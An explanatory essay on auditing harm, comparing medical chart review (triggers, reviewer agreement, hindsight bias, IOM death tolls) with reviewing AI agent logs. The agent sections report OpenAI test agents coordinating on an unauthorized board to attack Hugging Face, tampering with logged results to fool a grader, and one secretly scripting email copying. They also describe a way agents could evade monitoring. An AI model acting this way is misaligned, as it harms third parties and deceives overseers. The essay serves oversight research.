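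A 2025 preprint, *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis*, tested this arrangement in medicine, placing a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, between the triggers and the doctors at ten emergency departments in one US health system. Three established triggers picked out suspicious cases, such as those of patients who came back within 72 hours and were admitted. Emergency physicians then reviewed a random sample of 317 of these cases for missed chances to make the right diagnosis, and the model was evaluated against their judgments.

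The model's performance depended heavily on the trigger. It caught 85.7 percent of the errors among the 72-hour returns, or 18 of 21, judging by the published percentages. It caught every error among patients who returned within ten days and went to intensive care, but there were apparently only five such errors. Among patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours, it caught 55.6 percent of the errors, or 10 of 18.

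The preprint emphasizes that 97.0 percent of the 72-hour returns the model cleared contained no error. But only about 11 percent of all the 72-hour returns contained one, so a reader who cleared every chart without opening it would have been right about 89 percent of the time. The preprint also reports that reading only the flagged charts cut review time by up to half without missing errors, but this can be true only of the groups in which the model caught every error.

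False alarms would be a bigger problem in agent logs. The model wrongly flagged 43 percent of the error-free 72-hour returns. Doctors can tolerate this when one suspicious chart in nine contains an error. At the same false-alarm rate, a model reading the 980,000 unflagged sessions in the hypothetical audit would pass more than 420,000 harmless ones to the experts. Error rates may differ between hospital charts and agent logs, but a model screening unflagged sessions would have to be far more selective. The preprint doesn't show whether a model could be, because a trigger had already flagged every chart in its main comparison.

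The hospitals' quality staff also rated how useful the model's case summaries were. The summaries averaged 4.1 out of 5 for advising individual clinicians but only 1.4 for changing how the system worked.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers reviewed the logs of a serious incident at OpenAI. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment for the assessment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods and findings.

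OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* called the actions an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the tests. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*.

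The researchers first received about 285 transcripts, each the log of one agent's run. OpenAI had selected them with a trigger search, looking for signs of the intrusion. To check what the search had missed, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the researchers could match only three of these to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. By that estimate, the trigger search had missed about 70 percent, more than twice the share that the triggers missed in the hypothetical audit.

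OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, from agents whose logs mentioned the message board. This simpler rule for selecting transcripts worked much better. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another 6 to a likely author. METR estimated that the agents in its final set of about 1,300 transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The researchers could check this because the board was a separate record of the same events. An auditor of ordinary sessions could use customer complaints or backups in a similar way.

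Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the researchers used another AI model to read most of them. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The AI readers made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

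The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR could not rule out that the AI readers had deliberately misled it, since they ran on one of the two models involved in the incident.

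Even so, METR reconstructed the order of events and the division of work among the agents. It showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR also searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. METR was less certain about motive, but learning how an automated scorer would grade them seemed to matter more to the agents than stealing the answers.

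The terms that OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on did not cover, among other questions, how much damage the attack did, how training had produced the behavior, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The researchers also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

### Are logs better than charts?

A log is usually a fuller record of actions than a medical chart, but it can have gaps. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's computing environment was reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

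Some of the entries were also false, because agents had tampered with the results that the log recorded in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it acknowledged that it might have missed subtler ones. The agents wrongly believed that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, which gave them a reason to alter the record. A company that tells its agents about an audit could create the same incentive.

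In a separate review in July and August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. The two organizations published a summary on October 22. They estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more capable agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

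Logs record an agent's actions better than their effects. A log may show that a payment went through but not that the money reached the wrong person. Harm from something the agent failed to do is even harder to see. HeadTopics reported that the Texas A&M team used a program to inspect the final state of the files and data and decide whether harm had occurred, rather than relying on the agent's account. This works only for harm that stays inside the computer system.

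Many logs contain the agent's written reasoning, which has no close equivalent in a patient's chart. It can be revealing, as when some OpenAI models wrote about cheating on a test before they did it. But Ezell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite research that found penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behavior. Reviewers should therefore treat the reasoning as evidence about the cause, as they would a doctor's note, and check it against what the agent did.

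Even the developer may be unable to identify a cause. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them, so this was a near miss. OpenAI thought the behavior might come from training meant to help models resist prompt injection but said it was uncertain, according to Hindustan Times.

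Investigators of AI agents can rerun a case, which hospital reviewers cannot do. The Texas A&M researchers built two versions of each incident, one with the suspected cause and one without it, and compared the results. They reproduced the original harm in 96 of the 108 tests, but sometimes had to use older or weaker models or adjust the setup. None of the five current models repeated the mistakes more than about 30 percent of the time. A successful rerun therefore shows that the suspected cause can produce the harm, but does not prove that it did so in the original case.

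Access is the other large difference. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. These rules protect privacy, but they can keep flagged sessions long after ordinary ones are deleted. An auditor would have to draw the sample of unflagged sessions within the first month, and if a customer discovered a loss in the sixth week, the log might no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs longer for riskier work, such as financial decisions. They also recommend including redacted logs in incident reports and giving fuller ones to investigators who ask.

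The company that owns the logs also decides who reads them. The Harvard researchers chose their own records at random from 51 hospitals, whereas OpenAI selected the first transcripts that METR saw. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR could say whether the cuts mattered, and it stated that they removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Shortly before the investigation began, METR argued that outside investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The terms were tighter for the monitoring review published in October. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public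 received a broad summary. The Straits Times reported that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

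## Judging whether harm could have been prevented

Two readers of the same chart often agree that treatment injured the patient. They agree much less often about whether better care would have prevented the injury, because to judge that they must compare the treatment with care the patient never received.

An appendix by Brennan and colleagues describes a middle-aged man with rectal bleeding. His doctor did a limited examination of the lower bowel, found nothing and reassured him, although the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, after he had lost 14 kilograms, he went into hospital with colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The Harvard reviewers blamed the advanced cancer on negligent care, because a proper investigation might have found it while it was still curable.

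To reach that verdict, the reviewers had to estimate what a fuller examination almost two years earlier would have shown and whether treatment would then have worked. They also had to decide how thoroughly a reasonable doctor would have investigated the bleeding. They made these judgments knowing that the man had cancer, which his doctor had not known.

### Agreement beyond chance

To test how much such verdicts depended on the reviewer, the Harvard researchers had a second team review all 318 flagged records from two hospitals. In 89 percent of the records, the two teams agreed on whether there was an adverse event, and in 93 percent they agreed on whether there was negligence.

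The second figure looks better, but it is misleading. Few of the records contained negligence, so two teams that gave out verdicts at random would still have agreed most of the time that there was none. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each team says yes. One team found adverse events in 56 of the 318 records (17.6 percent), and the other found them in 48 (15.1 percent). At those rates, two teams judging at random would both say yes in 2.7 percent of records and both say no in about 70 percent, so chance agreement is about 73 percent. The same calculation for negligence gives 91 percent.

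| | Adverse event | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviews found it | 35 | 4 |
| Only one review found it | 34 | 21 |
| Neither review found it | 249 | 293 |
| Observed agreement | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| Chance agreement | 72.6% | 91.3% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |

For adverse events, kappa is (0.893 − 0.726) ÷ (1 − 0.726), or 0.61. For negligence, it is (0.934 − 0.913) ÷ (1 − 0.913), or 0.24.

The reviews disagreed about negligence in fewer records than about adverse events, yet kappa was far lower for negligence. This is partly because a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when a finding is rare. But agreement was also poor in the raw counts, as both reviews found negligence in only 4 of the 25 records where at least one did.

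Brennan and colleagues pointed out that kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted any evidence of negligence, rather than only cases where reviewers thought negligence more likely than not. They also noted that the two reviews found similar totals (16 and 13 cases of negligence), which suggested that the overall rate was accurate even if some individual verdicts were not. This is a fair defense of the statewide rate, but similar totals show only that the two teams were about equally strict, and both could have been too strict or too lenient. Similar totals also don't help establish whether a particular patient received negligent care.

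Agreement can be poor even on whether care caused an injury. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 American and Canadian physicians read the same 319 case reports, each about a patient who had a new or worsening problem after leaving hospital. The physicians had training similar to the Harvard reviewers' and used a similar six-point scale.

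One physician attributed 7 percent of the problems to medical care, while another attributed 68 percent. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. All 30 physicians agreed in seven cases that the patient's disease was responsible, but they never all blamed medical care. The physicians' experience, country and history of lawsuits did not explain the differences. One reason for the lower kappa may be that Forster and colleagues compared individuals, whereas the Harvard test compared review teams.

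### Rating the preventability of deaths

Reviewers can rate how preventable a death was instead of answering yes or no. They can choose from five categories, from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable, or estimate the probability that better care would have saved the patient. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) tested whether the choice of scale matters in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*.

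The data came from two older sets of reviews in which doctors had rated each death on both scales. In the British set, 22 doctors reviewed the deaths of 191 patients over 65 with respiratory complaints. In the American set, 13 doctors reviewed 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. Hayward and Hofer had already used the American records to estimate preventable deaths.

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases. In Britain, the reliability of a single review was 0.27 on both scales, so 73 percent of the variation was noise. In the United States, it was 0.23 on the five-category scale and 0.22 on the probability scale.

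Only 7 to 17 percent of the variation came from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others. Most of it, 58 to 71 percent, came from other kinds of inconsistency. A reviewer might have rated the same death differently on another day, or reacted unusually to a particular case. Training reviewers to be equally strict would therefore remove only a small part of the inconsistency.

Noise also inflates the number of preventable deaths. If 2 of 100 deaths are preventable, and reviewers identify both but wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 98, they will report about seven preventable deaths. In both countries, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9 percent of actual reviews. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the estimated noise, the share fell below 1 percent of deaths.

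The lower figure is an estimate of what a typical reviewer would conclude, and that conclusion could still be wrong. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argued that these ratings can at best rank cases by quality of care, and that nobody should use them to count casualties.

### How many reviewers are enough?

Averaging several independent reviews cancels out some of the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* reviews when a single review has reliability *r*:

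reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If the reliability of a single review, *r*, is 0.25, averaging two reviews raises reliability to 0.40, and averaging four raises it to 0.57. Twelve reviews give 0.80, which Manaseki-Holland and colleagues took as the standard for deciding whether a particular death was preventable. Reaching 0.90 would take 27 reviews. A hospital that wants only an overall rate needs far fewer reviews per death, because it can also average across deaths.

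Forster and colleagues reached a less demanding number by asking instead how likely a case was to be a true adverse event when reviewers agreed that it was. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that infers hidden categories from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. In their model, a case had at least a 95 percent chance of being a true adverse event if all three reviewers said it was.

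That result depends on how common adverse events are. In the model, an estimated almost half of the cases had adverse events, and a typical reviewer was estimated to recognize 64 percent of these and correctly clear 83 percent of the other cases. If only 5 percent of cases had adverse events, three positive votes from equally accurate reviewers would mean about a 74 percent probability of a true adverse event.

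The method also assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they share a bias, the model will count their shared mistakes as correct. In the same model, a case was more than 99 percent certain to be an adverse event if only 14 of 30 reviewers called it one.

*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) applied latent class analysis to all 480 deaths at one Canadian hospital over three months. A nurse and two doctors prepared a neutral summary of each case. Four physicians then independently rated each death from 0 to 100 for preventability. Eighty percent of their ratings were zero, and the reliability of a single rating was just 0.14.

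The model divided the deaths into two groups. The smaller group contained 8.4 percent of the deaths (95 percent confidence interval, 5.2 to 11.6). Kobewka and colleagues called these deaths "possibly preventable" because even in this group, a reviewer had a 50 percent chance of giving a rating of 25 or less. They concluded that only some of these deaths were truly preventable but could not tell which ones or how many.

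Their estimate of the benefit from adding reviewers is doubtful. They reported a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four ratings, but if a single rating has a reliability of 0.14, the Spearman-Brown formula gives only 0.39.

### Hindsight bias

Adding reviewers cannot correct a mistake that they all make for the same reason, such as hindsight bias. Everyone who reviews a death knows that the patient died, and this can make the death look more foreseeable than it was.

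*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes the original experiments. Fischhoff gave Israeli students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read an added sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome from the facts in the account.

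English-speaking students who did not know the outcome of the war gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, compared with 57.2 percent among those who had read that the British won. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 of the experiment's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

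The ending also changed which facts the students thought were important. Those who read that the British won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than those who read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, a chart reviewer who knows the final diagnosis may give too much weight to the one symptom that pointed to it.

Fischhoff acknowledged that learning an outcome can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind about how likely it was. In a second experiment, he therefore asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who did not know. In a third experiment, students who had read an ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to students who had not read it.

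Later research suggests the effect is real but varies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect (a correlation of 0.17). FORRT's online record of replications, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff thought. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an event in hindsight lowered their average estimate from 58.9 to 49.2 percent when asked to judge it as if they did not know the outcome.

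### The same care with a different ending

Reviewers of medical care face a related problem called outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles more highly when the results were good, even though they knew they had all the information available to the decision maker. Participants who were asked said outcomes should not affect their ratings.

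Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested doctors in the same way. They took 21 cases in which anesthesia had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practicing anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

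Severity of injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. When a temporary injury became permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When a permanent injury became temporary, the share rose by 28 points.

Both versions of every case included an injury, so the experiment could not show how the anesthesiologists would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested this with other doctors in a Dutch experiment, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 doctors, mostly in emergency medicine, four cases that ranged from excellent to poor care. Each case a doctor read had a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome.

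Outcomes made a large difference to ratings of care in three of the four cases, but no significant difference in the fourth, a case of headache in which the care was excellent.

| Case and quality of care | Rated adequate, bad outcome | Rated adequate, no outcome | Rated adequate, good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
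| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome led many doctors to condemn care they would otherwise have accepted. In the chest pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect, leading more doctors to accept poor care. A hospital that reviews care only after an injury will therefore tend to judge the staff involved too harshly, and will overlook equally poor care that happened to end well.

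The bias can also affect evaluations of doctors in training. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. They gave decisions an average of 5.25 out of 10 when the outcome was bad and 6.26 when it was good. Scores of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

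### Which remedies work?

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the best-supported remedy for this bias. In a commentary on diagnostic mistakes, AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet, recommends doing this and having an independent panel assess the process of care. The Dutch results show how much the ratings can change when doctors do not know the outcome.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is harder with real charts, because nobody can judge whether a death was preventable without knowing that the patient died. But a hospital could divide the work between two reviewers. One would decide whether treatment caused the injury. The other would read the record only up to the disputed decision and judge whether that decision was reasonable. The hospital would have to remove later notes that reveal the outcome and mix in records of patients who did well, so that the second reviewer wouldn't assume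 every case had ended badly.

Structured questions help reviewers look at the same parts of a record, but they do not by themselves produce consistent verdicts. The doctors in the British and American death reviews had at least a day of training and used forms that guided them through the notes, yet reliability was below 0.3. Fixed criteria are easier to apply to narrower kinds of harm. Kobewka and colleagues recommended that hospitals track hospital-acquired infections and medication errors instead of preventable deaths, because the first two require less subjective judgment.

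Probability ratings did not improve reliability, but they did reveal some confusion. In three of the British reviews, doctors called a death "definitely" preventable but put the probability of preventing it at 5 percent or less.

Adding reviewers reduces random error only if they work independently. Kobewka and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which discussion between reviewers did not make peer review more reliable. Under the reporting guideline *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, researchers should state whether reviewers worked alone or together and how they reached consensus. Readers need to know this because high agreement means little if the reviewers settled their differences first.

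### Judging the actions of AI agents

Experts who read an agent's logs also have to judge both whether harm occurred and whether the agent made an error. They may easily agree that the agent deleted a folder of customer records but disagree about whether it should have asked first. An audit should therefore have at least two experts rate the same sessions independently, and publish their agreement on harm separately from their agreement on error.

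Percentage agreement would be almost useless for judgments of harm, because harm is so rare in ordinary sessions. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, experts found harm in 2 of 2,000 unflagged sessions. If a second group found harm only in two other sessions, the groups would agree on 99.8 percent of sessions, but kappa would be about zero.

A company that wants a language model to do the judging should first check how well it agrees with human experts, because a high detection rate is not enough. In the medical preprint on missed diagnoses, the model caught most of the errors among the 72-hour returns. But the published percentages imply that it agreed with the doctors on only about 60 percent of those charts, when chance would have produced about 52 percent, for a kappa of about 0.17. Most of the disagreement came from false alarms, which do less damage in a first screening than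 in a final judgment. The doctors' judgments were probably unreliable too, so even an excellent model could not have matched them perfectly.

Language models make it easy to collect a dozen reviews of one session, but reviews by copies of the same model are not independent. If one copy accepts an agent's misleading account of its own actions, as happened in METR's investigation, the others may well do the same. The Spearman-Brown formula would then greatly overstate how much the extra reviews improve reliability. Using different models should help, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

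### Cutting the log and changing the ending

Hiding the outcome from a reviewer is much easier with an agent than with a patient. Software can cut the log just before the disputed action, so the reviewer sees what the agent had been told and found out by then, but not what followed. The reviewer can then say what a careful agent should do next before learning what this one did.

Reviewers can sometimes guess the outcome from where a log was cut. If every excerpt stops just before a command to delete something, they will soon learn to expect an accident. Auditors can avoid this by including harmless sessions cut at similar points. A language model used as a reviewer may also recognize a well-publicized accident from its training data, and then cutting the log will not hide the outcome.

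An auditor could also copy the design that Caplan and colleagues used. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup. In one version of the log, a backup exists and the user loses nothing, while in the other there is no backup and the user loses a year of records. The agent knew the same things and made the same decision in both, so any difference in how reviewers rate its decision is outcome bias. Each human reviewer would have to see only one version, but a language model can judge both in separate sessions without remembering the first. The auditor could then measure the model's bias directly and discard the model if it showed too much.

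### What reruns can and cannot show

Doctors who judge whether harm was preventable have to imagine what would have happened with better care. With an AI agent, investigators can sometimes test whether a proposed safeguard would have helped by rerunning the task many times with and without it.

Suppose the agent deletes the customer folder in 30 of 100 reruns, but in only 3 of 100 when a rule requires it to ask before deleting anything. The rule would then prevent about 90 percent of the deletions. A panel of chart reviewers could not produce this estimate, which does not depend on anyone's opinion about what was foreseeable.

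Even so, an agent may act differently each time it runs. If it does no harm in 100 reruns, the accident may have been rare. By the rule of three used earlier, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent, which would mean up to 300 accidents a day for an agent that performs the task 10,000 times a day.

Investigators may also be unable to recreate the situation. Websites change, other people respond differently, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. An agent that recognizes a rerun as a test may behave more carefully than it did during the original task.

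Hindsight can also influence the choice of safeguard. Once investigators know that the agent deleted a folder, a rule about deletion is the obvious one to test. If they test it only on the session that went wrong, they will see its benefit but not how often it interrupts harmless sessions. It might interrupt thousands of them, and users who are constantly asked for confirmation may start approving requests without reading them. Investigators should therefore rerun a sample of ordinary sessions with the rule in place.

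Finally, people still have to judge what standard the agent or its operator should have met. Reruns can show that a confirmation rule would probably have prevented the loss of the folder, but whether a reasonable company would have had such a rule before the accident depends on what it knew and what precautions were normal at the time. Ideally, people should judge this before they learn how much the customer lost.

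## From a sample of records to a national death toll

The Harvard team and its successors counted injuries in a few states. The Institute of Medicine estimated a national death toll by scaling two of those counts up to the 33.6 million hospital admissions of 1997. It collected no data of its own and did not print the calculation, but its chapter on the two studies gives most of the numbers needed to repeat it.

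### Rebuilding the two figures

The upper figure is easy to reproduce. Start with all admissions, then take the share with an adverse event, the share of those events that ended in death, and the share that reviewers thought preventable:

33.6 million × 3.7% × 13.6% × 58% ≈ 98,000

The same steps with the Utah and Colorado results do not give 44,000.

| Step | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
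|---|---|---|
| Admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Adverse events | 3.7%, or 1,243,000 | 2.9%, or 974,000 |
| Deaths after adverse events | 13.6%, or 169,000 | 6.6%, or 64,000 |
| Preventable deaths | 58%, or 98,000 | 53%, or 34,000 |
| Published figure | 98,000 | 44,000 |

The Institute of Medicine supports its figure of 44,000 deaths with a note that lists hospital statistics and two papers by Thomas and colleagues but gives no formula. The published sources do not show how the committee calculated the figure. It may have used a higher preventable share for deaths than for all injuries. According to the surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2016), re-analyses of the two studies put the preventable share of the deaths at 54 to 69.6 percent. Multiplying 64,000 deaths by 69.6 percent gives nearly 45,000, which could be the origin of the figure, though this is a guess.

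Other candidates fit less well. The Institute's chapter also reports that 265 of 459 adverse events in Utah and Colorado were preventable, which is 58 percent rather than 53 and would give a toll of about 37,000 deaths. In an article for the American Council on Science and Health, an emergency physician named Dunn accused the Institute of exaggerating a projection of 25,000 deaths. That number matches the deaths from negligent events alone (33.6 million × 2.9% × 29.2% × 8.8%), which are only some of the preventable deaths.

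Even the match for New York may be partly luck, because sources differ on the share of deaths that were preventable. *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really* (Leape, 2001) gives 180,000 deaths from medical accidents, 98,000 of them preventable, which implies a share of 54 percent. Elsewhere in its chapter, the Institute gives the preventable share of the New York injuries as 70 percent, which would raise the toll to 118,000. *To Err is Human: Understanding the Data* (Parsi, 2004) tries to explain the calculation but leaves out the preventable share, and describes 98,000 as the deaths from all adverse events. That total would be 169,000.

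The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2000) pointed out that the same research group produced both figures, from different states and different years. The figures are therefore not the bottom and top of a range, and someone could just as well read them as a 55 percent fall in deaths between 1984 and 1992. A real range would have to include sampling error, which is considerable because the samples contained few deaths. Dunn counted 154 deaths after adverse events in the New York records. In Utah and Colorado, 6.6 percent of 587 events is about 39 deaths, each representing more than 1,600 deaths nationally. If those 39 came from a simple random sample, chance alone could have put the 44,000 estimate anywhere from about 31,000 to 60,000.

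### Patients who might have died anyway

In July 2000, three researchers at Indiana University published the first detailed criticism, *Deaths due to medical errors are exaggerated in Institute of Medicine report* (McDonald, Weiner and Hui, 2000). They objected that the Harvard study had no comparison group. Hospital patients are often very ill, and some of those who suffered an adverse event would have died anyway. *IOM error report called exaggerated, inaccurate* quotes a passage in which they argued that blaming adverse events for all 13.6 percent of the deaths means assuming that equally sick patients who avoided such events would all have survived.

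If, hypothetically, 10 percent of the injured patients would have died anyway, the injuries caused only 3.6 percentage points of the 13.6 percent death rate. The New York calculation would then give about 26,000 preventable deaths instead of 98,000.

McDonald and colleagues tried to supply the missing comparison from the Harvard data. They called all the patients whose records the nurses had flagged a high-severity group and reported 1,069 deaths among them. Dividing those deaths by the 7,743 flagged records that doctors reviewed gives a death rate of 13.8 percent, so the patients with adverse events seem to have died no more often than the rest.

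Leape (2000), in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, replied in the same issue of JAMA that this comparison was circular. Death was one of the criteria for flagging a record, so the comparison group necessarily included the patients who died. He pointed out that if death had been the only criterion, the group's mortality would have been 100 percent. The other criteria did not select especially sick people. A fever or a hospital stay in the previous year was enough to flag a record, while someone who had a heart attack without complications might not meet any criterion.

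Leape was right about the comparison, but he conceded that the Harvard data could not provide a better one. In his own reading of the deaths that reviewers had blamed on negligence, 14 percent of the patients were severely ill and the error tipped the balance. In the other 86 percent, the error was a major factor in the death. One patient had signs of a blocked intestine that went untreated for more than 24 hours. The intestine ruptured, and the patient died of overwhelming infection.

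This answers the suggestion that most of the dead were already dying. It is weaker evidence for any particular number, because Leape had not published the analysis and belonged to both the Harvard team and the Institute's committee. He also acknowledged that hindsight bias may have inflated the count. Negligent deaths made up 88 percent of the deaths the study attributed to error, so the figure of 98,000 depends largely on judgments of negligence, on which the two Harvard review teams had agreed poorly.

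Leape's other defense was that chart review misses so much harm that the true toll must be higher. Neither study, for example, covered surgery outside hospitals. He also cited an estimate of 500,000 surgical infections a year and a controlled study in which such infections raised mortality by 4.3 percentage points, which together suggested 20,000 deaths. For this kind of harm, the kind of comparison McDonald and colleagues wanted did exist, although hospitals could not have prevented every infection. But evidence that reviewers missed injuries does not show that they attributed deaths correctly. Reviewers could have made both mistakes, and nobody had measured which was larger.

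### The undocumented step

Later in 2000, Dartmouth researchers Sox and Woloshin tried to trace the Institute's numbers back to the published studies. In *How many deaths are due to medical error* (2000), they confirmed that adverse events occurred in 2.9 to 3.7 percent of admissions, but they could not confirm the number of deaths. The original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event or formally tested whether reviewers agreed when identifying one. Sox and Woloshin called the methods behind the estimate of 98,000 deaths highly subjective and could not determine how the estimate of 44,000 was made.

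Troyen Brennan, who led the New York study, had already said much the same. Parsi quotes him saying that the doctors who read the records in the two studies had not judged whether errors caused the injuries. Dunn writes that Brennan and Thomas later classified the Utah and Colorado events themselves, and that Brennan wrote that their decisions did not necessarily reflect the views of the average physician. Skeptical Scalpel explains that the re-analyses also relied on case summaries rather than the full records.

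One of the summaries describes a 39-year-old woman who developed fever and pain from a bile leak three days after her gallbladder was removed. She spent four days in the hospital under observation. The reviewers called the leak preventable. Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon, disagreed, because whether it was preventable depends on which duct leaked, and the summary doesn't identify the duct. A surgeon who cuts the main bile duct has usually made an error, but a leak from a tiny duct that nobody could see during the operation is usually unavoidable.

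Nobody seems to have rebutted this point directly. Leape had conceded in July that the doctors' reliance on their own judgment was a serious weakness. He thought their mistakes in each direction might have canceled out, but said nobody knew. In an interview for Relias Media's *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*, Sox said the committee should have published exactly how it made the calculation and what it assumed. He still agreed with the committee's main message, and said the toll would be too high whether the correct number was 44,000 or 4,400.

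### The veterans' hospitals

In a July 2001 study in JAMA, Hayward and Hofer examined what reviewers mean when they call a death preventable. Doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died in seven veterans' hospitals in 1995 and 1996. They rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. Hayward and Hofer then estimated that, with optimal care, only 0.5 percent of the patients would have survived for three months in good condition.

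The last two percentages suggest very different national totals. Between 2000 and 2010, 715,000 to 776,000 people a year died in American hospitals. Six percent of those deaths is 43,000 to 47,000, close to the Institute's lower figure, while 0.5 percent is fewer than 4,000. Newspapers reported 5,000 to 15,000, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, but neither percentage gives a total in that range.

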